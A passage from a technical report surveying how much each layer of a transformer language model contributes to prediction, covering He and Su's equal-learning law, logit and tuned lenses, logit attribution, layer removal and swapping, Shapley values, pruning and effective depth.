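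The layer normalization step matters because it divides each token's hidden state by that state's own standard deviation, and no single set of regression weights can reproduce that. By contrast, doubling every hidden state would leave PR unchanged, since the regression could halve its weights. He and Su leave out the learned scale and shift, which also makes no difference to PR. These treat every token alike, so the regression can compensate for them as long as no entry has a scale of zero. Batch normalization has no effect on PR either, as He and Su point out, because it rescales each entry by the same amount for all tokens.

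Normalizing the hidden states is easier to defend than the choice of text. The next layer of a pre-LN model normalizes the hidden state before using it, so the regression's input is close to that layer's. He and Su also found that plain standardization, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, works as well as the model's own method. Normalization affects how smooth the decline in PR looks, but the overall fall is about the same without it. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, the plots in He and Su's first version run from roughly 0.88 to 0.81 in both cases.

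### What a correlation near −1 allows

Even if we accept PR as a measure of prediction, a correlation near −1 does not establish that the steps between layers are equal. The line can still bend, and a smooth curve illustrates by how much.

Let x stand for depth, scaled so that the first layer is at −1 and the last at 1, and let the total fall in log PR by depth x follow the curve

y = x + a(x² − 1/3)

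up to a constant and a choice of units. If a is 0, the curve is a straight line and every layer contributes equally. Otherwise the slope at depth x is 1 + 2ax. For a between 0 and 0.5, the layers do least at the bottom, where the slope is 1 − 2a, and most at the top, where it is 1 + 2a.

With many evenly spaced layers, the variance of x is 1/3, the variance of x² is 4/45, and the two are uncorrelated. The strength of the correlation between y and x is then

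r = 1/√(1 + 4a²/15)

Because a is squared and multiplied by a small fraction, a visible bend lowers the correlation very little. Solving for a at r = 0.997, the best value in He and Su's main results, shows that the steepest step can be up to 1.9 times the flattest. The limit rises to 3.5 times at r = 0.99 and 8.4 times at r = 0.98. At r = 0.968, the flattest layer can contribute nothing. These limits assume that a smooth bend accounts for all of the departure from a line. If random scatter accounts for some of it, the bend must be smaller.

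Unevenness between neighbouring layers is even harder to detect. Mistral 7B has 32 layers. If log PR stayed flat for four layers, dropped, stayed flat for another four, and so on, with seven equal drops in total, seven layers would account for the whole decrease after layer 1 and the other 24 for none of it. The correlation between log PR and layer number would still be −0.993, stronger than for any of the six Mistral models on any text.

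He and Su say only that the reduction per layer is roughly constant. Measuring how much the layers differ would require the change in log PR at each layer and an estimate of how much that change varies between text samples.

### The midpoint claim

He and Su state that a model has reached half of its predictive capability at its middle layer. Whether this is true depends on how we measure capability. It follows from the law if we measure the change in log PR after layer 1.

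It also nearly holds if we count the fall in PR directly. If q is the last layer's PR divided by the first layer's, then under the law the share of the fall completed by the midpoint is

1/(1 + √q)

This comes to 51% in GPT-1 and 54% in Mistral 7B, where PR falls from about 0.66 to 0.48. The choice of scale would matter much more if PR fell further. In the 20-layer image classifier, separation fuzziness fell to near 2% of its starting value, and 88% of that fall came in the first half of the layers.

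The answer changes if capability is measured from zero, as the share of variation in the next token's index that a model can explain (1 − PR). The values below are rough because they come from the scales of He and Su's plots, and the middle values assume the law holds.

| Model | Explained after layer 1 | Explained at the middle | Explained after the last layer | Middle as a share of last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
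| GPT-1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 79% |
| Llama 1 13B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 88% |

By this measure, all three models have more than half of their final capability after layer 1 and well over half at the middle layer. The regression explains some of the variance by chance, but the claim still fails after correcting for that. For Llama 1, with 51,200 tokens, the correction lowers the middle layer's share from 85% to about 81%.

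It is reasonable to prefer the logarithm of PR. If the target were an ordinary measurement and the regression's errors were normally distributed, the corresponding loss would be half the logarithm of PR plus a constant. Reducing PR by a given factor would then always reduce the loss by the same amount, and the midpoint would be halfway through the change in loss after layer 1.

But this also shows that PR measures little of what GPT-1's layers contribute. Eleven steps at a decay ratio of 0.993 would lower that loss by only 0.039, or a 4% fall in perplexity. Either GPT-1's top eleven layers add very little to its predictions, or PR misses most of what they add. The second is much more likely, since a 12-layer model would hardly be worth training for a 4% gain over its first layer. And if PR misses most of the improvement, an even fall in PR doesn't show how the missed part is divided among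 the layers.

### The steady decline

All 160 correlations in He and Su's results are negative, so the general decline does not depend on which text is used. In the models they checked, it also persisted with a shuffled vocabulary, with a different measure and without the extra normalization.

The correlations can also rule out the possibility that one layer produces the whole fall in log PR. If a single layer halfway up the stack did so, the correlation would be about −0.866, and a single drop anywhere else would give a weaker one. Mistral's correlations on BookCorpus, from −0.850 to −0.874, are close to that value, so those results alone give little evidence of how the fall is distributed across layers. On C4, the correlations for all 20 models are much stronger than that. A linear regression predicts the next token's index increasingly well as depth increases, and the gains are spread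 through the stack.

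## Predictions read out of intermediate layers

Decoding avoids PR's dependence on how a tokenizer numbers its vocabulary. The researcher turns the hidden state after each layer into a probability for every token, then scores those probabilities as if they were the model's real output.

Researchers use two kinds of score. One is the cross-entropy loss, which gives each layer's decoding gain. The other is the distance from the model's own final output, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

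KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the model's final distribution over tokens and q is the one decoded after some layer. KL is zero when the two match, and it grows when q gives low probability to tokens to which p gives high probability. If the final distribution gives "Physics" 0.8 and "poetry" 0.2, and the decoded distribution gives each 0.5, KL is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19.

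The two scores can move in opposite directions. When a model's final prediction is wrong, a layer that shifts the intermediate prediction towards it lowers KL but raises the loss. KL also reaches zero at the last layer, no matter how bad the final prediction is.

### The logit lens

Written as a formula, with W for the output matrix, the logit lens is

qₗ = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

In a pre-LN model, this is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe two reasons this can go wrong.

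One is that later layers may add much the same vector whatever the text is. The output matrix is trained with that vector included, so leaving it out distorts every decoded prediction in a similar way. To measure the distortion, Belrose and colleagues averaged the decoded probabilities over many positions and compared them with the averages of the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL at most layers. (A bit is about 0.69 of the units used above.) The averaged final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

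The other reason is that layers can store the same information in different directions of the vector space, while the output matrix fits only the last layer's directions. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation in the hidden states changes steadily from layer to layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as very informative in the last third of a network but often producing gibberish in early layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, the top decoded token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The logit lens can therefore understate what early layers do.

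### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before decoding:

qₗ = softmax(W · Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ maps from layer l's basis to the last layer's, and the vector bₗ approximates what later layers add on average. Researchers freeze the model and train Aₗ and bₗ separately for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between the layer's prediction and the model's final output.

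In the three-layer example from the start of the report, the first number in the hidden state already indicates the next word once layer 1 has run, but the output matrix uses only the third number. A tuned lens can learn to multiply the first number by 30 and put the result in third place. It then gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 after layer 1. Measured with the tuned lens, the entire 0.64 fall in loss therefore occurs at layer 1, whereas with the logit lens it occurs at layer 3.

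In GPT-2 XL, Aₗ has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million. A lens with that many weights could learn to predict text better than the model does, so Belrose and colleagues train it to match the model's output rather than the true next token. They also score it on text they did not use to fit it.

To check whether the model uses the directions the lens relies on, they erased these directions one at a time from the hidden states of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Directions that mattered more to the lens at layer 18 also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that the model forms a next-token prediction at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that because the lens's corrections are trained to match the final output, they may hide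 intermediate steps and make early predictions resemble the final one too closely.

Other lenses give a different picture of the same kind of hidden state. In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces Aₗ with the average effect that small changes in hₗ have on the final hidden states at the current and later positions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, this lens gave words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" in the middle layers, and the next token became dominant only in the last few. Fitting a lens to the next-token output alone would not favor such words, so the layer at which a prediction seems to form depends partly on what the lens was built to find.

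### Splitting the final logits by layer

Direct logit attribution divides the finished prediction among the layers, using the fact that the logits are a sum of one term per layer once the final normalization's scale is fixed. The researcher runs the model, records that scale, s, and treats it as a constant. With RMSNorm, and with its learned scale folded into the output matrix's row wᵢ for token i, the logit is

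zᵢ = wᵢ·h₀/s + wᵢ·(a₁ + m₁)/s + … + wᵢ·(a_L + m_L)/s

for a model with L layers. Layer normalization splits in the same way, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and its learned shift adds one constant term.

In a made-up model, the hidden state has two numbers. The logit of "Physics" minus the logit of "poetry" is twice the first number divided by the scale, which is the root mean square of the two numbers. The embedding is (1, 1), layer 1 adds (0, 6), and layer 2 adds (6, −6), so the final state is (7, 1) and its scale is 5.

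| | Hidden state afterwards | Scale of that state | Logit difference by logit lens | Direct attribution (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 7) | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | (7, 1) | 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The attributed terms add up to the final difference of 2.8. Layer 1 gets zero because it does not change the first number. With the logit lens, the same layer appears harmful because the difference falls from 2.0 to 0.4. The layer has only lengthened the hidden state, which makes the normalization shrink the first number more than before.

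However, layers that contribute equally to the logits may not reduce the loss equally. Suppose two layers each add 1.4 to a logit difference that starts at zero. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 after the first layer and to 0.06 after the second, so the first gets about three times as much credit if we measure by reduction in loss.

### How predictions change with depth

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten maths word problems. At each layer, they measured the KL divergence from the final output and the overlap between that layer's five most likely tokens and the final five. Around the middle of the network, KL begins to drop and the overlap begins to rise sharply. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the current token, and their layer-skipping experiments support this.

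The curves are good evidence that layers in the second half bring the prediction closer to its final form. The flat first half is harder to interpret, because the logit lens could produce a flat curve whether those layers do little for the prediction or do a lot in a basis that the output matrix doesn't fit.

Tuned-lens curves from other models suggest that the basis used to read out a layer's prediction matters a great deal. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, Belrose and colleagues found lower perplexity with the tuned lens than with the logit lens at every depth. Perplexity also tended to fall with each successive layer, including the early ones. This agrees with He and Su that predictions improve with depth, but it doesn't show that every layer improves them by the same amount.

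Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, show that the predictions read from a single model can depend heavily on the lens. They gave four models passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and recorded the top-ranked token after each layer. In early layers, this token was usually outside the thousand most frequent under the logit lens, but very common under the tuned lens. With the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions after layer 1, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

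Gupta and colleagues call these early predictions statistical guesses, which later layers refine as more context becomes available. But a tuned lens could predict common tokens without using the hidden state, because the vector bₗ alone can encode how often the model predicts each token. To test for this, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common top prediction in early layers, which suggests that the hidden states do contribute to this prediction, although the test covers only one token.

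They also argue that if the lens caused the pattern, common tokens would dominate at every layer. This argument is less convincing, because a lens needs to rely on token frequencies only where the hidden state contains little other useful information, which is most likely in early layers.

Predictions develop less steadily across the layers of newer models. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for three models that take images as well as text, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked each model whether a photograph contained a certain object. The probability of "yes" fluctuated considerably in early and middle layers before it converged, and the answer flipped more often when they blurred the image or added noise.

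The last layers can make a prediction worse. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Gemma 4 models sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit symbols with known probabilities, so the true next-token distribution can be calculated. Tuned-lens predictions from intermediate layers came closer to this distribution than the final output did, even though the study had trained the lens to match that output. Some late layers must therefore have increased the loss on these sequences. When Belrose and colleagues put wrongly labelled examples in the prompt, predictions decoded from some earlier layer were more accurate than the final ones for most models and tasks. Both kinds of input are unusual, so late layers may not often make predictions worse on ordinary text.

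### Easier to read, with no new information

If late layers only refine a prediction from information already in the residual stream, why couldn't a lens read the same prediction earlier? A layer can't add to the information about the context that the hidden states at all positions jointly contain, a limit that information theory calls the data-processing inequality:

I(context; Hₗ) ≤ I(context; Hₗ₋₁)

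Hₗ stands for the hidden states at all positions after layer l, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

So the earlier hidden states must already contain the information needed for the prediction, but reading it may take a more complicated calculation than a lens can do. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers, x and y, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The next word is "Physics" if they match and "poetry" if they don't. Together the two numbers determine the word, but no weighted sum of them helps to predict it, because each value of x occurs equally often with both words, and so does each value of y. The best prediction from a weighted sum gives each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69.

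Now suppose a feed-forward network computes the product xy and writes it to a third number. The product is 1 when x and y match and −1 when they don't, so a lens that multiplies it by 3 gives the correct word a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The layer has added no information about the context beyond what x and y already contained, but it has contributed to the prediction by doing a calculation that the lens can't do. A decoding gain therefore measures how much easier the next token has become to read with a particular lens.

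Layers can also make the prediction easier to read and other information harder to read. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes to recover details of an image from the hidden states of a model answering a question about it. Probes on the best hidden states recovered most details nearly perfectly, including the colours of background objects that the question never mentioned. For image noise and the features of the object it asked about, the best hidden states always came from an intermediate layer. When they probed decoded logits instead, the last layer was best. The final logits for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information that could change the answer, such as how noisy the image was.

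### What an average can hide

All the loss and KL curves above are averages over many predictions, so they can fall evenly even when each individual prediction improves abruptly. For example, a ten-layer model might process a text of 1,000 tokens, with each token's loss staying at 5 until one particular layer lowers it to 1, where it remains. If each layer does this for a different 100 tokens, the average loss falls by exactly 0.4 per layer, from 5 to 1. The average curve is then a straight line, although each token's loss changes at only one layer.

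A law of equal factors can arise in the same way. Suppose each layer settles a tenth of the tokens that are still unsettled. The average loss above the floor of 1 then shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each layer, from 4 to 3.6 to 3.24. PR is also a total over many tokens, so log PR can follow a straight line even if the layers contribute very unevenly to the prediction of each token.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) decodes every layer and computes −ln p of the true next token at each position. This gives each token its own curve across layers, which shows which tokens the model already predicts well early on and which need its full depth. Other researchers record the saturation layer, after which the top-ranked token stops changing.

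In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to find saturation layers, the layers at which the top prediction settles, in GPT-2 XL. They ran the 48-layer model on 60,000 tokens of news text. The saturation layer can differ even when the predicted word is the same. At two positions in one text, the final top prediction was "artist", but it settled at layer 25 in one case and layer 40 in the other.

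Layers after saturation can still change the loss and the KL divergence without changing the top prediction, because the lower-ranked tokens may still be changing. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the second-ranked token tends to settle after the first, the third after the second, and so on down to the fifth. They suggest that the model moves through a series of tasks, one for each rank.

However, an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights showed the same order for the first four ranks, so part of the pattern must come from the architecture. One plausible cause is that each update is small compared with the growing residual stream, which gradually stops the ranking from changing. The top rank would also settle first because the highest scores in a random list tend to be further apart than those below them.

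Gupta and colleagues grouped predictions by part of speech, using the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. Roughly 60–80% of the top predictions in early layers change by the final layer, so early guesses are not reliable.

The tokens in answers to factual questions also settled at different depths. In three-token answers, the first token Pythia predicted became its top-ranked candidate at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This makes sense because earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New" and "York" do for "City".

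Harder predictions generally seem to settle in later layers. Belrose and colleagues found that answers Pythia 12B learned later in training also tended to settle in later layers. This held on all eleven multiple-choice tasks they report, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. Settling also depends on where the relevant information is in the prompt. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* gave models several documents and a question about one of them. The gap between the layer where the correct token first ranked highest and the layer from which it stayed highest was widest when the relevant document was near the middle of the prompt.

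Gupta and colleagues tested the division of work between layers without using a lens. They took the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later layer. After the later insertion, the early layers of the multiple-choice run could affect that position's answer only through attention, so the later layers must have been selecting among options that the inserted state already contained.

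In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B the two layers didn't match, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral" highly, which wasn't an option. For these tasks, then, early layers gather the possible answers and later layers select one. The later layers produce most of the visible change in the top-ranked answer, but their selection depends on what the early layers gathered.

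Individual predictions also depart somewhat from the thought experiment, since they can flip several times before they settle, and their probabilities keep changing afterwards. A layer can also correct some predictions while spoiling others, so two layers with the same average gain could differ greatly in how many predictions they change. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts corrected and spoiled predictions separately in models that fill in blanked-out tokens.

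## What happens when a layer is removed

A lens can show what the hidden state contains after a layer, but not whether the model needs that layer. Later layers might reach the same prediction without it. To find out, researchers skip the layer, here called s, and compare the hidden states and output probabilities with those from a normal run on the same text.

### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues recorded two such differences. One is the change in what each later layer does. If uₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁ is layer l's update in the normal run and u′ₗ is its update when layer s is missing, then

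relative change = ‖uₗ − u′ₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. A value of 0 means layer l makes the same update as before, and a value of 1 means the difference between the two updates is as long as the original update.

The other measure is the distance between the output probabilities with and without the layer, ‖p − p′‖. If skipping a layer lowers "Physics" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises "poetry" from 0.2 to 0.5, the distance is 0.42. Its maximum is √2, or about 1.41, which occurs when the model goes from giving one token a probability of 1 to giving a different token a probability of 1.

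Like the logit lens analysis, most of these experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum of each measurement over all positions and problems, because some late layers might matter only rarely. They repeated parts of the analysis on the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and on three Qwen 3 models.

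In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work, mostly independently of one another.

They then separated a layer's effect on the current prediction from its effect on future ones by skipping the layer at a chosen position and all earlier ones, and measuring the change only at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few near the top. Some of this is unavoidable. A layer's output at one position can influence later positions only through attention in a higher layer, so the last layer can't influence them at all, and the one below it can do so only through the last layer's attention. But the design of a transformer doesn't explain why the effect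 is already so small just above the middle.

These results support equal contribution if a layer's contribution means how much it changes the prediction at its own position, which is also where He and Su measured PR. They count against it if contribution includes what the layer supplies to later layers and later tokens. An early layer's output at the position of "love" can help predict "Physics" and many of the words after it, while a late layer's output there helps predict little beyond "Physics".

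Even the finding for the current prediction is limited, because each layer's score is its largest effect on any single prediction. A layer that overturns one confident prediction in a thousand can score close to 1.41, as can a layer that overturns all of them. The result therefore shows that removing any late layer greatly changes at least one prediction in the ten maths problems, but not that the layers matter equally on average. The distance also doesn't depend on the correct next token, so a large value may mean a better prediction or a worse one.

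The division into halves isn't universal either. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers seemed to depend little on what earlier layers had computed at previous positions. The model began to combine information across positions around layer 40, and from then on nearly all the earlier computations mattered.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Most single layers appear dispensable when results are averaged over many tokens. Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other barely raised perplexity. They point out that researchers had already seen the same pattern in residual networks for images.

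Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version of this test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens from the Pile. They report that removing a layer other than the first leaves the most likely token unchanged at 72–95% of positions. Without the first layer, every model spreads its probability over many tokens and becomes useless.

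These findings could be consistent with those of Csordás and colleagues if each late layer is vital to a few predictions and unimportant for most. The average effect of removing a late layer would then be low and the maximum effect high. But the two sets of experiments also differ in models and text, so a direct test would need to measure both the average and the maximum in the same runs.

Lad and colleagues also swapped neighbouring layers, so that layer l+1 ran before layer l. In the middle of the network, this did less harm than deleting a layer. A swap keeps both updates in the residual stream and changes only each layer's input. If neither layer's update depended on the other's output, the order would make no difference. The small damage from swaps is therefore further evidence that neighbouring layers depend little on each other, even when their updates matter for prediction.

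Another test is to overwrite one layer's weights with another's, which shows whether the other layer can perform the same function. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared this replacement with swapping the two layers' positions. In the 24-layer version of GPT-2, replacing one layer with the other changed the output by a KL divergence below 0.10 for 98 of the 276 possible pairs. For the pair made up of the first two layers, the divergence was 2.60. Swapping did no more harm than replacement in any model tested, and in two Pythia models the difference in harm grew during training. Two layers that can run in a different order therefore aren't necessarily interchangeable.

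From their experiments and earlier work, Lad and colleagues propose that a model passes through four stages of inference.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and the model fails without its first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features such as a word's meaning in context | Linear probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers, while logit-lens predictions remain uncertain |
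| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidate next tokens | Feed-forward units that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Units that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them, and feed-forward outputs get larger |

Researchers tested the last stage by running some layers twice. Repeating a block of five layers in the second half of the model made its final predictions more confident, and repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the model improved some benchmark scores.

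Removing layers wouldn't be enough to reveal these four stages, because it mainly distinguishes the layers at either end of the network from those in the middle. Most of the evidence for the boundaries between them comes from probes, lenses and studies of individual units. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and say that one layer may take part in several stages. If they are right, layers can contribute equally to the prediction while doing different kinds of work.

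Removing the first layer does the most damage, and the law of equi-learning does not cover that layer. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding because it puts each token into the form that the rest of the network uses.

### Why single removals don't add up

A layer can have zero removal damage because another layer compensates when it is removed. Suppose a model has two layers and must choose between "Physics" and "poetry", whose logits start equal. Layer 1 adds 3 to the logit of the correct word. Layer 2 does the same, but only if the two logits are still equal. With both layers, the loss is 0.05. Removing either layer leaves it at 0.05, so each has a removal damage of zero. Removing both raises the loss to 0.69.

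In the earlier three-layer example, by contrast, layers 1 and 3 each had a removal damage of 0.64, equal to the whole improvement, because neither worked without the other.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the improvement so that the shares always add up to the total. Let v(S) be the fall in loss when only the layers in set S run, compared with running none. We add the layers one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each layer with the change in v when it joins. A layer's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. For two layers,

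φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

In the redundant pair, the layer added first gets the full 0.64 and the other gets nothing. In the pair that must work together, the layer added second gets the full 0.64. Averaged over both orders, each layer in either pair has a value of 0.32.

| | Redundant pair | Pair that must work together |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement with one layer | 0.64 | 0 |
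| Improvement with both | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Removal damage of each layer | 0 | 0.64 |
| Shapley value of each layer | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Two layers can therefore have equal Shapley values whether the model needs both or can lose either one as long as it keeps the other.

Removing a layer can also exaggerate its importance, because later layers then receive unfamiliar inputs. Suppose layer A adds 10 to the logit difference between "Physics" and "poetry" for every text. Layer B subtracts 10, then adds 3 if "Physics" is correct or subtracts 3 if "poetry" is. Together they give the correct word a lead of 3. Layer A provides no information about which word is correct, but without it the model always strongly favors "poetry", and the average loss rises from 0.05 to 3.50. Removing both layers would give a loss of only 0.69, the same as guessing.

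One remedy is to replace the layer's output with its average over many texts instead of deleting the layer. For layer A the average is 10, so the replacement changes nothing and the damage is zero. Lad and colleagues chose plain deletion so that they could compare the results with those from their swaps.

Shapley values also have this problem because they average over many incomplete models. Layer A's value is −0.43 and layer B's is 1.07, because A alone makes the model assign a high probability to "Physics" for every text.

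A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion possible combinations of layers, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of these combinations. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) plots such an estimate for each layer. Shapley values can be very uneven even when all the layers but one contribute equally, if those layers depend on the remaining one. Suppose a 32-layer model can't do anything without its first layer, and each of the other 31 lowers the loss by 0.1 once that layer is present. The first layer's Shapley value is then 1.55, half of the total improvement, while each of the others gets 0.05.

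### Removing many layers

Developers sometimes prune a model, which here means deleting a set of layers to make it smaller and faster. Researchers have to test the pruned model itself to learn how much performance it has lost, because the damage from removing each layer alone doesn't add up to the damage from removing them together.

*ShortGPT* (March 2024) reports removing enough layers to cut a model's parameters by about 25% while keeping about 90% of its performance. It ranks layers by "Block Influence", which is the cosine-based measure of update size from the start of this report, averaged over many tokens. It first removes the layers that change the hidden state's direction the least.

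Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a single block of consecutive layers. To choose it, they measured the angle between the hidden states entering and leaving each possible block of a given length, and picked the block with the smallest angle. They reasoned that removing a block disrupts the model least when the next layer's new input resembles its old one. They then "healed" some of the pruned models by training them further on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

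On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, accuracy stayed roughly level as layers were removed, then fell sharply to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. Healing improved accuracy only modestly.

Without healing, next-token loss rose sharply at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and linearly through that point as more layers were removed. In Llama 2 70B, the slow rise continued until at least 80% of the layers had been removed.

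Multiple-choice accuracy can stay the same even when a model becomes much less confident in the correct answer. If the probability of the correct letter falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the other three letters get about 0.23 each, the model still answers correctly, but its cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 1.20. So the flat stretch in MMLU accuracy doesn't show that the deleted layers contributed nothing to prediction.

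The straight line after healing looks more like equal contribution, since removing each further layer adds about the same amount of loss. But healing changes the weights of the remaining layers, so they can learn to do some of what the removed layers did. The result therefore measures how well a shorter model can recover, not how much each layer did in the original. Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last. Before healing, this was much worse than choosing the block by angle, but after healing the two methods were almost equally good.

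The choice of layers matters more when nobody retrains the model. In Garcia's tests on Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen by how similar its hidden states were to its neighbour's raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the one chosen by the swap test raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that deep layers are partly redundant because many of their attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Removing those heads leaves performance close to normal.

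Which layers of a model are redundant may depend on the objective used to judge them. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that when Kim and colleagues changed the objective, they found different layers redundant in the same Llama and Qwen models.

### What pruned models can still do

Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning lowered Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. MMLU scores initially stayed level, even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers take this as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. The difference can't be due only to answer format, because HellaSwag, like MMLU, is multiple-choice.

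More recent work supports the finding that mathematics is especially sensitive to layer removal, although the vulnerable layers aren't always deep. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing early layers lowered accuracy on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, by up to 6 percentage points, and the losses continued into the middle layers. HellaSwag was sensitive to fewer layers.

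*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing a single layer could severely damage a model's performance on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test. Summaries of news articles held up much better, except when removing the layer made the model's writing break down in general. The study also tested the model on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, to separate arithmetic from the ability to write a long solution. The model had to produce only one token, but removing layers near the middle still made the correct one much less likely. Failures on these sums corresponded to the drops on GSM8K, so faulty arithmetic probably explains many of the wrong solutions.

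Pruned models can also choose correct answers from a list when they no longer produce them on their own. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that a model could answer both with and without a list of options before pruning. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still picked it from the list, so a multiple-choice test would miss the damage.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes another failure that short tests miss, in models that write out long chains of reasoning. It prunes the models by setting a share of their weights to zero (the sparsity), so it is only indirect evidence about removing whole layers. As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the models failed to finish far more often on maths problems they had previously solved, while the share of finished but wrong answers barely changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 50% sparsity, allowing 65,536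 tokens instead of 16,384 cut the share of unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5%. But accuracy hardly improved, so most of the newly finished answers must have been wrong.

### Effective depth

Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers do little for later computation led to the idea of effective depth, the number of layers a model uses to build new features before it turns to refining its prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define it in three ways:

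- the layer where updates, on average, stop pointing against the hidden state and start pointing along it
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the two predictions' five most likely tokens first exceeds 0.3

They applied these definitions to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The results below, given as a share of all layers, are for the instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K.

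| Model | Layers | By update direction | By KL divergence | By top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth grows roughly in proportion to total depth, so larger models also have more layers that only refine the prediction. Under any one definition, the share of ineffective layers is fairly stable across model sizes, but it varies greatly between definitions. In the 14B model, it is 31% under one definition and 4% under another. The KL measure can also fail badly. For one 1.5B model trained to reason at length, it gave an effective depth of layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

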